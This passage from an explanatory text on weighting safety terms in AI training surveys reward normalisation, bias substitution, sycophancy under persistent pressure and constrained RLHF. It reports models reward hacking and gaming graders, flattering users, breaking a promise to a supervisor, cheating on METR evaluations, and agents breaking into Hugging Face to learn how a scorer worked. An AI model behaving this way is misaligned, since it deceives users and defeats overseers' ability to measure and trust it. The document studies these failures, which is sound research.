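A developer can also lower the influence of a safety term without changing its weight. A popular training algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) generates several responses to each prompt. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average total reward from the response's total reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

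*MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that when GRPO adds several rewards together, the advantage it computes mostly follows whichever reward varies most. If the rewards are independent, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. For example, if a quality score has a standard deviation of 3 and a safety score has a standard deviation of 0.5, both with a weight of 1, the correlations are 0.99 and 0.16. The safety score therefore has little effect on which responses the model learns to produce. *MO-GRPO* proposes rescaling each reward by its variability, which prevented reward hacking in tests on translation and instruction following.

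Dividing by the group's standard deviation also discards information. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, consider a group of two responses scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. If the first response passes both checks and the second passes neither, their advantages are 0.71 and −0.71. The advantages are the same if the first response passes only one check. If the checks are for correctness and safety, a correct and safe answer therefore gets no more reinforcement than a correct but unsafe one would have in its place. Normalising each reward separately raises the advantage for passing both checks to 1.41.

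Liu and colleagues found that if one objective is much easier than the rest, a model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. Raising the weight on the harder objective did not always help. Giving the easier reward only when the harder one had reached a threshold produced better results. Their experiments balanced accuracy against format, length and bugs in code, so they are only indirect evidence about safety. Safety could also be the easier objective. If a model can earn the safety reward by refusing every request, that reward might crowd out helpfulness.

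### When a penalty moves the problem

The booking assistant is one example of displacement, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe more generally in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They study corrections that make a reward depend less on one unwanted feature of responses, such as length. They judge a correction by comparing the policies that result from optimising the original and corrected rewards, checking whether true quality rose and whether any other unwanted feature changed.

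| | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Quality stays the same | No visible effect | Neutral substitution |
| Quality falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Developers usually test a correction on an audit set, a fixed collection of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can reliably distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if the true quality of every response is known. Their proof keeps the audit set, the reward and the correction the same and changes only the starting model.

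A small version of the construction has three features, length, confidence and accuracy, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is the sum of all three, although users benefit only from accuracy. The correction removes length from the sum. The features are uncorrelated in the audit set, so the correction appears to work perfectly there. But in the starting model, length may be correlated with the other features. Rewarding length then also changes confidence and accuracy, and removing that reward reverses the change. At an optimisation pressure of 1, if a feature has a correlation of 0.5 with length, removing the reward for length shifts that feature's average by half a standard deviation.

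| Longer answers from the starting model tend to be | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| Less accurate and less confident | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| More accurate and less confident | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| More accurate | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit gives the same result in all four rows, but a developer can tell them apart by measuring the trained policies. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is sufficient if the measurements cover true quality and every unwanted feature. In practice nobody has a complete list of unwanted features, so such a test can rule out substitution only among the features listed.

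The proof assumes that the audit set differs from the starting model's own output. If a developer instead audits a large sample of that output, they can use the formula for the optimal policy to calculate each response's weight after training and, in principle, how every feature will change. Under strong optimisation, nearly all the weight falls on a few rare responses, so the sample might have to be enormous. It is usually simpler to train the model and measure the result.

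### A length penalty in practice

Lamparth and colleagues also looked for substitution in real training runs. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an open reward model, and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. They trained four models at each of three values of λ and tested them on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

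| | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended. At λ = 8, the models were also wrong more often on TriviaQA and more confident in their answers. Their confidence also became less informative. When comparing a right answer with a wrong one, they were more confident in the right one 65% of the time, down from 72%. Training without the penalty caused none of these problems. MMLU accuracy held up, so a developer who tracked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success.

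Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence. Reward models tend to score confident answers highly, and a length penalty discourages the hedging that makes answers longer. But confidence rose by only four percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the damage is lost accuracy. The researchers did not test whether the reward for confidence caused that loss. If it didn't, overcorrection would be a better description. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is also wide (29% to 52%), and the experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

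The length penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy (last row of the table), although one was plausible. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit users whom the community had blamed. They found that replies endorsing the user were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty could favour flattery in this kind of advice. The training experiment, however, tested factual questions, and its starting model already gave up 65% of its correct answers when challenged, which left limited room for an increase.

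In an earlier experiment, correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO, which trains on preferences without a separate reward model, and applied it to a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The correction changed how win rates varied with KL divergence, but they still rose and then fell. At low divergence the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one, although it won more often once the comparison allowed for length. They suggest that the correction might even make over-optimisation worse. They did not measure which other features the corrected model exploited, so their result is consistent with displacement but does not demonstrate it.

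Some corrections for length bias do work. Lamparth and colleagues retested two published methods by using five reward models to pick the best of several responses. One method, by Huang and others, fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Across all prompts together, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But the selection is among responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the correlation became negative for all four newer reward models. Response quality on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, fell for two reward models and rose for two. The other method, by Fein and others, removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations. It brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models and improved quality for four of them.

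Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested them. Another twelve reported improved quality after optimisation but did not track the other unwanted features, so those corrections may still have worked well.

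### A reward for style that spread

In 2026 OpenAI traced an odd verbal habit in its models to one of its rewards. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT after GPT-5.1's launch. The reward was for style and the episode did not involve a safety term, but it is relevant here because OpenAI could trace the reward's effects beyond the setting it was designed for.

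ChatGPT users could choose a personality called Nerdy, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs containing those words higher.

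Training applied that reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Yet as creature words became more common with the instructions, their use without the instructions rose by nearly the same proportion, from a much lower base. OpenAI attributes this to the model generalising what it had learned, and also describes a feedback loop in which a model's outputs become examples for later fine-tuning. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

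OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. Although the personality was never available in GPT-5.5, the model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI resorted to instructing the model not to mention them in Codex, its coding tool.

The evidence that the reward favoured these words is strong, but the evidence that it caused the wider habit is weaker, because OpenAI did not report training a comparison model without it. If the effects of a reward do spread like this, rewarding warmth in a companion personality might make a model more sycophantic about medical questions, where nobody intended the reward to apply. The benefits of rewarding candour might spread just as easily.

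### Safety examples mixed into other training

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answer was always right, so these examples only showed the model agreeing. The model got better at mathematics, but it also began to confirm wrong answers that it could have corrected. This sycophancy spread to other mathematics and, more weakly, to questions about capital cities and medical advice.

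The researchers tried to prevent this with examples in which an assistant corrects users who are wrong about capital cities, and they compared several ways of using those examples. They ran a similar comparison in a second experiment on emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of good conduct to try to keep its behaviour normal on every other subject.

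Simply mixing these examples into the training data did not help, and in the medical experiment it made general behaviour slightly worse. Giving them more weight improved general behaviour, but the model learned the medical task less well. Azarbal and colleagues plotted task performance against good behaviour elsewhere and found a trade-off between the two for every method. In the medical experiment, the best trade-offs came from DPO and from a KL penalty that discouraged the model from changing its responses on the good examples. A KL penalty also looked promising in the arithmetic experiment, but with six runs per method the margins of error were wide.

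The KL penalty is itself a weighted safety term. With the same few examples and the same loss of task performance, it preserved more good behaviour than plain mixing did, so the form of the safety term mattered in this experiment as well as its weight. Azarbal and colleagues found that its coverage mattered too, since only corrections about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that topic.

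A similar trade-off appears when the training task is harmless. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports fine-tuning two models (7 and 8 billion parameters) on a mix of refusals of harmful requests and general-purpose data. Larger gains in safety came with larger losses in general ability, whichever general-purpose dataset was used.

Better examples can make this trade-off much milder. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained models on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. Mixing in randomly chosen examples of good answers gave mediocre protection and made some of the models' replies incoherent. The researchers then selected the examples by comparing how well an aligned model and several deliberately misaligned models predicted each answer. With L for a model's average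 prediction loss per token, the score of an example is roughly

(L_misaligned − L_aligned) / L_aligned.

If the aligned model has a loss of 0.5 on an answer and the misaligned models average 1.5, the score is 2. Such an answer is likely from an aligned model and unlikely from a misaligned one, so a model can't learn it well while becoming misaligned. The highest-scoring examples included many refusals, which Kaczér and colleagues removed because the refusals made replies to ordinary questions less coherent. The remaining examples prevented most of the general misalignment, and the models still learned both harmless tasks and the narrow task in the training data. This worked better than any other method they tried, although they say no method is perfect yet.

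Kaczér and colleagues had less success with KL penalties, which stopped their models from learning an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic. Their result probably differs from that of Azarbal and colleagues because the penalties applied to different data. Kaczér and colleagues penalised changes in the model's responses on the task data, where it had to change to learn, while Azarbal and colleagues penalised changes only on the examples of good conduct.

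### A sycophancy score that held

OpenAI released GPT-5 three months after the withdrawn GPT-4o update. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ChatGPT traffic and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons at length before answering. In early A/B tests with real users, the main model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

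GPT-5's lower sycophancy is what one would expect if the new term was large enough to make the total reward favour correction over agreement. The evidence has the same weaknesses as that for GPT-4o's failure, because OpenAI published neither the term's weight nor a comparison with a GPT-5 trained without it. GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4o in many other ways that might have reduced sycophancy. The score on the fixed test could understate GPT-5's sycophancy if the scoring method resembled the one used in training, since the model might have learned to exploit that method's errors. The A/B tests are more convincing because they sampled replies to real users, although they too depend on some way of recognising sycophancy.

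OpenAI called the figures preliminary. It made no similar claim about emotional dependence on the model, which it found hard to measure, partly because such dependence seemed rare.

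## What changes when something searches for the failure

GPT-5's sycophancy scores are averages over a fixed set of conversations or a sample of ordinary traffic. Such an average describes a model well when prompts arrive without regard to how it will handle them. But a low average failure rate is a poor guide to how often the safeguard will fail in an adversarial regime, where something selects prompts or responses because the safeguard fails on them.

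### Who does the searching

The training process searches without intent. It favours high-scoring responses, including those that score well only because the reward model overrates them.

A capable model can search for the failure by working out what its grader checks and acting on that. To do this, it must represent the grader in some way, which it doesn't need to do to pad or flatter. It can do this without any intent to harm anyone or any plan beyond its current task.

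People often keep pressing a model without intending to defeat a safeguard. Someone who is sure that traffic lights detect cars by their weight may argue for twenty minutes just to hear that they are right. The argument continues until the model gives in, so it selects for failure whatever the person's motive.

### Average and worst-case guarantees

An average-case guarantee limits how often a model fails over a stated distribution of prompts, while a worst-case guarantee limits the probability of failure on each prompt in a stated set. A weighted safety term gives at most an average-case guarantee, because training penalises harm averaged over the training prompts. The constraint E[C] ≤ d also limits an average, so replacing the weighted penalty with this constraint does not by itself prevent failures on the worst prompts.

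Repetition alone can make a small failure rate matter. If a safeguard fails with probability p on each attempt, independently of the other attempts, the probability of at least one failure in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of triggering the failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. A developer who tests the model with 1,000 prompts therefore has a 37% chance of seeing no failure.

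The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of failure and that earlier outcomes don't affect later ones. Suppose one model fails one time in 1,000 on each prompt, while another always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. Both have an average failure rate of 0.001.

| Probability of at least one failure | Every prompt fails one time in 1,000 | One prompt in 1,000 always fails |
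|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random prompts, tried once each | 63% | 63% |
| One random prompt, tried 1,000 times | 63% | 0.1% |
| One more try of a prompt that has already failed | 0.1% | 100% |

The 63% figure is therefore too high for someone who keeps repeating a question that the model answers consistently, and too low for someone who learns from each reply or has heard from another user which prompt works.

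*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces an unwanted behaviour. If a model answers n queries once each, with elicitation probabilities p₁ to p_n, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n). Much of this risk often comes from a few queries with high probabilities. A typical test has hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model answers billions a day, so the worst queries may never appear in the test.

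Jones and colleagues estimate the missing part by extrapolation. They found that each time n grows tenfold, the logarithm of the elicitation probability of the worst 1/n of queries shrinks towards zero by a roughly constant factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 fails once in a million tries and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so its magnitude has fallen by a third. If the pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 fails about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.

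The method used tests of at most 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. But it assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, which isn't true when a person adapts each query to the last reply.

### Users who don't give up

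In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in five-turn conversations. In some, a simulated user asked a question containing a false premise, then asked for clarification, repeated the claim more confidently, offered an anecdote and expressed disbelief. GPT-4o judged whether the model was still correcting the mistake. DeepSeek-r1 kept correcting it longest, for an average of 3.2 turns. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both averaged 2.9, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged less than 1.5.

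Ignorance explains only part of this. Hong and colleagues took the false premises that models had failed to challenge and asked the models directly whether they were true. Depending on the model, 51–75% of the answers were correct.

Models resisted much better in debates, where they had instructions to defend a position and the user repeated the same bare disagreement every turn. OpenAI's o3-mini held its position for 4.97 turns out of five and the largest Qwen2.5 model for 4.90, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lasted only 0.83. Larger models and models trained to reason generally did better.

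These scores reward stubbornness as well as honesty. *FIGS* (2026), a later test of multi-turn sycophancy, criticises the benchmark because its users never give a valid reason to change position, so a model that ignored all evidence would get a perfect score.

Counts of changed answers also need a control, because models sometimes change their answers when nobody has objected. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) gave models a planted verdict, followed by a neutral remark from the user. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, the open model OLMo-3 7B abandoned the planted verdict with an average probability of 0.46. Finished assistants change their answers less often. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the question "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, while false claims from the user reversed 13–27.5% of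 correct judgements.

The best evidence for recent models comes from *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which extended the conversations to 25 turns. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, played a sincere but mistaken user who was impossible to convince and answered each reply with a new argument. *SPINE* used 100 questions with false premises and 100 that took a stereotype for granted. It counted a collapse only when the tested model asserted the false belief in its own voice, without conditions. The average turn of collapse in the table counts conversations without a collapse as 25.

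| Model | False premises: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Average turn | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Average turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 14.7 | 0% | 20% | 22.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 11.0 | 9% | 21% | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 7.8 | 30% | 55% | 15.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 6.0 | 41% | 62% | 13.1 |

The figures for false premises include the 2–8% of questions on which a model failed to give the correct position at the start. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 resisted best, though Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge. A human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

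A five-turn test would have given GPT-5.6 Terra a perfect score on the stereotype questions, but it collapsed on a fifth of them by turn 25. Assuming that challenges are independent can also make the risk look too high. Gemini collapsed on 41% of the stereotype questions after four challenges. If every challenge had the same independent chance of success on every question, Gemini would have collapsed on 96% of them after 24 challenges, compared with 62% in the experiment. Questions differ in difficulty, and Gemini was probably hardest to move on the ones where it had held out for five turns.

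Chance within a conversation seems to matter less than one might expect. Tang and colleagues repeated the false-premise test on DeepSeek V4 Pro at four temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words), and the model collapsed in 91–93% of conversations at each one. When Hong and colleagues reran two models with different random seeds, 90–95% of the outcomes matched. Rerunning a conversation is therefore far from an independent attempt.

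A model's failure rate under pressure depends on the user's skill as well as on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20% of the false premises by turn 5 when the user followed the fixed scripts from the earlier benchmark, and on 50% when the user adapted to its replies. Using a weaker language model as the user reduced the rate at turn 25 from 92% to 75%. The tested model and the questions stayed the same in these comparisons.

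Among models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the collapses they analysed. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed at turn 12 that traffic lights use weight sensors. Its reasoning described this as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out.

The simulated user is an extreme case, because a good explanation often convinces a real person. But the strict definition of collapse leaves out some bad replies. One model advised a traveller to act as if everyone in a country were a thief, and this did not count as collapse because the reply stopped short of endorsing the stereotype.

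### Models that reason about their grader

If the grader rewards only what the developer intends, a model that tries only to satisfy the grader will behave exactly like one that tries to follow the developer's intentions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

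The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and academic papers, written as though certain facts were true. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy uses the first style in 80% of its programs and the second copy uses it in 30%, the gap in the grader's favour is 50 percentage points.

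The opposing preference is essential because a model that had learned only what the grader likes might infer that users like it too, and comply for their sake. In other versions of the experiment, the opposing preference came from OpenAI's leadership, representing the developer, or from a fictional EU law. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

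They then tested checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. The gaps between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little.

Another test put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

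| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. Its behaviour changed because it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents that taught it this also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished at all costs.

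A reward-seeking model responds to the penalty it expects, so increasing a safety term's weight, λ, gives it more reason to avoid harm only where it thinks the grader will notice. More training prompts may not help either, because a reward-seeking model that predicts the grader correctly gets the same score as a well-intentioned one.

The definition does not specify a motive. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake or use it to protect some other goal, and the test would give the same result in either case. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains that a model can also hack its reward out of habit, without being reward-seeking.

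Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The results also do not show how the released o3 would behave, because the checkpoints predate safety training.

A model that looks for weaknesses in its tests can also spoil measurements of its abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The model exploited bugs in the evaluation and used strategies that the tasks forbade. On its standard test setup, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model.

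| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust, and warns that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. It was somewhat reassured by how visible the behaviour was, but said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

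In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

### How much of this applies to ordinary use

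Most people who use a chatbot are not trying to break it, and training on typical conversations has made models better behaved. A developer might reasonably care more about millions of ordinary users than about one who argues for 25 turns.

Data from real use partly support this. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and selected those where people sought personal guidance. Its automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and that the improvement extended to other subjects. Anthropic is reporting on its own models, but its figures, like the A/B tests of GPT-5, suggest that average behaviour can improve a lot.

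Ordinary conversations still contain some pressure. Kerns's *Selling Sycophancy* cites Anthropic's finding that users push back in 21% of conversations about relationships, against a baseline of 15%. The figures don't distinguish a single objection from a long argument, so we can't tell from them how many users come close to the conditions in Tang and colleagues' experiment.

That experiment gives some reason to think that better behaviour under light pressure carries over to heavy pressure. The four commercial models ranked in the same order at turn 5 as at turn 25, on both false premises and stereotypes. All four resisted stereotypes better than false premises. Tang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this is because safety training penalises endorsing stereotypes, while no comparable training teaches models to defend a fact against a persistent user. If they are right, a finite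 safety term can help considerably even against a determined searcher, though in this experiment it did not prevent collapse altogether.

Whether the average is the right measure depends on how the harm adds up. Flattering advice about a relationship mostly affects the person who receives it and the people around them, so halving the rate roughly halves the damage. When a single failure is enough to cause a disaster, halving the rate helps much less. Reducing the chance of failure per attempt from 0.001 to 0.0005 lowers the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent attempts from 63% to 39%, and a searcher can bring it back to 63% by making twice as many attempts.

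## Hard constraints and strict priority for safety

When a single failure could cause a disaster, developers may not want a model to trade safety for other rewards, however large. A hard constraint forbids this trade by limiting measured harm, and strict priority forbids it by ranking safety first. Both are easy to specify, but the training methods that implement them mostly use weighted sums, with weights that change during training.

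### Training with a limit on cost

The usual mathematical setting is a constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent's actions move it between states and earn rewards. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) defines the constrained version by adding one or more costs, each with a limit. The best policy earns the most expected reward among those whose expected total costs stay within the limits.

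*Safe RLHF* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach to language models. It scores helpfulness with a reward model and harm with a separate cost model.

An ordinary reward model would not work as the cost model, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave its predictions unchanged, so a limit of zero would mean nothing. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains how Safe RLHF fixes the zero point. The data record which of two responses is safer and also whether each one is safe or unsafe. With s = 1 for an unsafe response and s = −1 for a safe one, the loss for a pair is

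−log σ(c_worse − c_safer) − log σ(s_worse · c_worse) − log σ(s_safer · c_safer).

The first term trains the model to rank the pair. The other two train it to assign costs above zero to unsafe responses and below zero to safe ones. A cost of 2 corresponds to roughly 88% confidence that a response is unsafe.

The policy then has to maximise helpfulness, minus the usual KL penalty, subject to E[c] ≤ d. In practice, training maximises the Lagrangian

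E[r − λ(c − d)]

and alternates between two steps. It first improves the policy with the current λ. It then raises λ if the average cost exceeds the limit, and lowers it if the cost is below the limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a successor for models that also read images, gives the second step as

log λ_new = log λ + α · λ · J,

where α is a step size and J is estimated from a moving average of the cost model's scores. Suppose that the limit is zero, λ is 1, α is 0.1 and the average cost is 2. Then λ rises to 1.22. If the average cost drops to −1 at the next update, λ falls back to 1.08.

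At each step this is still a weighted sum. Safe RLHF divides the combined loss by 1 + λ, so at λ = 4 the cost receives 80% of the weight and the reward 20%. Unlike with a fixed penalty, developers choose the limit and the measured cost determines the weight. If a new reward model favours harmful responses more strongly than the old one, the average cost rises and λ rises with it, but only during training.

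*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that this kind of training lowered the measured cost of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, to prompts designed to provoke harm. A cost model scored the responses, so any harmful ones it misclassified as safe would have counted as improvements.

A changing λ reacts only after the policy has exceeded the limit, so many methods that use one do not guarantee that the policy stays within the limit during training. Zhang, Vuong and Ross use an earlier bound on how far an update can exceed the limit, but the bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for a discount factor of 0.99. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot control, adds that adjusting the policy and λ together can make training unstable. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead.

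### What an average conceals

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still produce an unsafe response. Suppose that 99 responses each have a cost of −0.1, which is barely on the safe side, and one has a cost of +9.9, which means the cost model rates it as almost certainly unsafe. The average is zero, so the policy meets a limit of zero.

Making harmless responses look even safer allows more harm. If the safe responses had a cost of −1.1 each, 99 of them would offset 11 responses at +9.9 each, so a tenth of all responses could be seriously unsafe.

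The best policy in a constrained problem can also depend on how often each starting state occurs, as Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman note in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025). For a language model, the starting state is the prompt, so adding thousands of recipe requests to the training prompts loosens the limit on answers about poisons if the recipes reliably receive negative costs.

One remedy, called rectifying the cost, is to count only the positive part of each cost, so that safe responses contribute zero and can't offset unsafe ones. The table compares three ways of measuring a batch of 100 responses.

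| Costs in the batch | Average cost | Average rectified cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 at −0.1 and one at +9.9 | 0 | 0.099 | 9.9 |
| All 100 at +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With a limit of zero, the first batch passes under the ordinary average and the second fails. Both fail under the rectified average. However, their rectified averages are almost equal, so a rectified limit above zero can still allow a few severe failures.

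If the rectified limit is set at exactly zero, the measured cost can never be below it, so λ can rise but never fall. If the cost model wrongly flags some harmless answers, λ keeps rising until the policy almost stops giving them.

Another remedy is to apply the limit to each prompt separately, so that safe answers about recipes can't offset harmful answers about poisons. This requires a different λ for each prompt, much as some robot controllers use a different multiplier for each state. Answers to the same prompt can still offset each other, so a prompt that gets 99 mild answers and one disastrous answer could pass.

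*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other successors to Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on expected cost with a high-confidence guarantee, because a measured average may be low by luck. For example, if 1,000 sampled responses average −0.05 with a standard deviation of 2, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about +0.05, above a limit of zero. Meeting the limit would take about 4,300 responses with the same average and spread. The guarantee still applies to an average, so low-cost responses can offset high-cost ones.

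The other successor, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs through a condition called dominance. In its simplest form, dominance means that the new policy exceeds any given cost no more often than a reference policy does. If 0.5% of the reference policy's responses have a cost above 5, a new policy with 1% above 5 fails, however safe its other responses are. The standard is relative, so if the reference policy has severe failures, the new one may have them too.

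For robots, *FAITH* uses the highest harm at any point along a path, so an hour of keeping a safe distance does not offset a robot arm hitting someone once. The equivalent for a language model would be a limit on the worst response it could ever give, but nobody can sample every response to check that the limit holds.

### Outcomes that no reward can offset

Strict priority goes further than a limit because it always ranks the safer option higher. Shakerinava and colleagues work out what preferences would justify this. They begin with the expected-utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which sets four conditions on preferences between gambles. Someone whose preferences satisfy all four chooses as if maximising the average of a single number.

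One of these conditions is continuity. Suppose you would rather have £20 than £10, and £10 than a fatal accident. Under continuity, some gamble between £20 and the accident is exactly as good to you as £10 for certain. People accept this kind of gamble when they cross a road to get a better price.

Shakerinava and colleagues replace continuity with an axiom called Safety First wherever one critically unsafe outcome is involved. Under it, any chance of that outcome makes a gamble worse than every gamble without it. They prove that no single number can represent such preferences. Two are needed, the probability of safety and, to break ties, the expected utility if nothing unsafe happens.

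Strict priority for safety is so demanding that a plan that cures a disease and has a 99.9999% chance of being safe ranks below a plan that achieves nothing and has a 99.99991% chance. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority suits only goals that people would not trade off against others, and say that such cases may be less common in practice.

They compare the three methods for choosing a route to a target. Part of the ground is unsafe, and the risk is the length of the route that crosses it. Strict priority gives a route around the unsafe area, while the penalty method, in their example, gives a shorter route across part of it. A constraint can produce either route, depending on the limit, and a limit of zero gives the same route as strict priority. A high enough penalty can also give that route, for the reasons that made some penalties exact in the courier example.

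If every route crosses unsafe ground, a constrained problem with a limit of zero has no solution. Strict priority still picks the route with the least risk, so it is useful when nobody knows in advance how low the risk can be. Unlike a constraint, it sets no level of risk above which even the safest route should be rejected.

### Algorithms for strict priority

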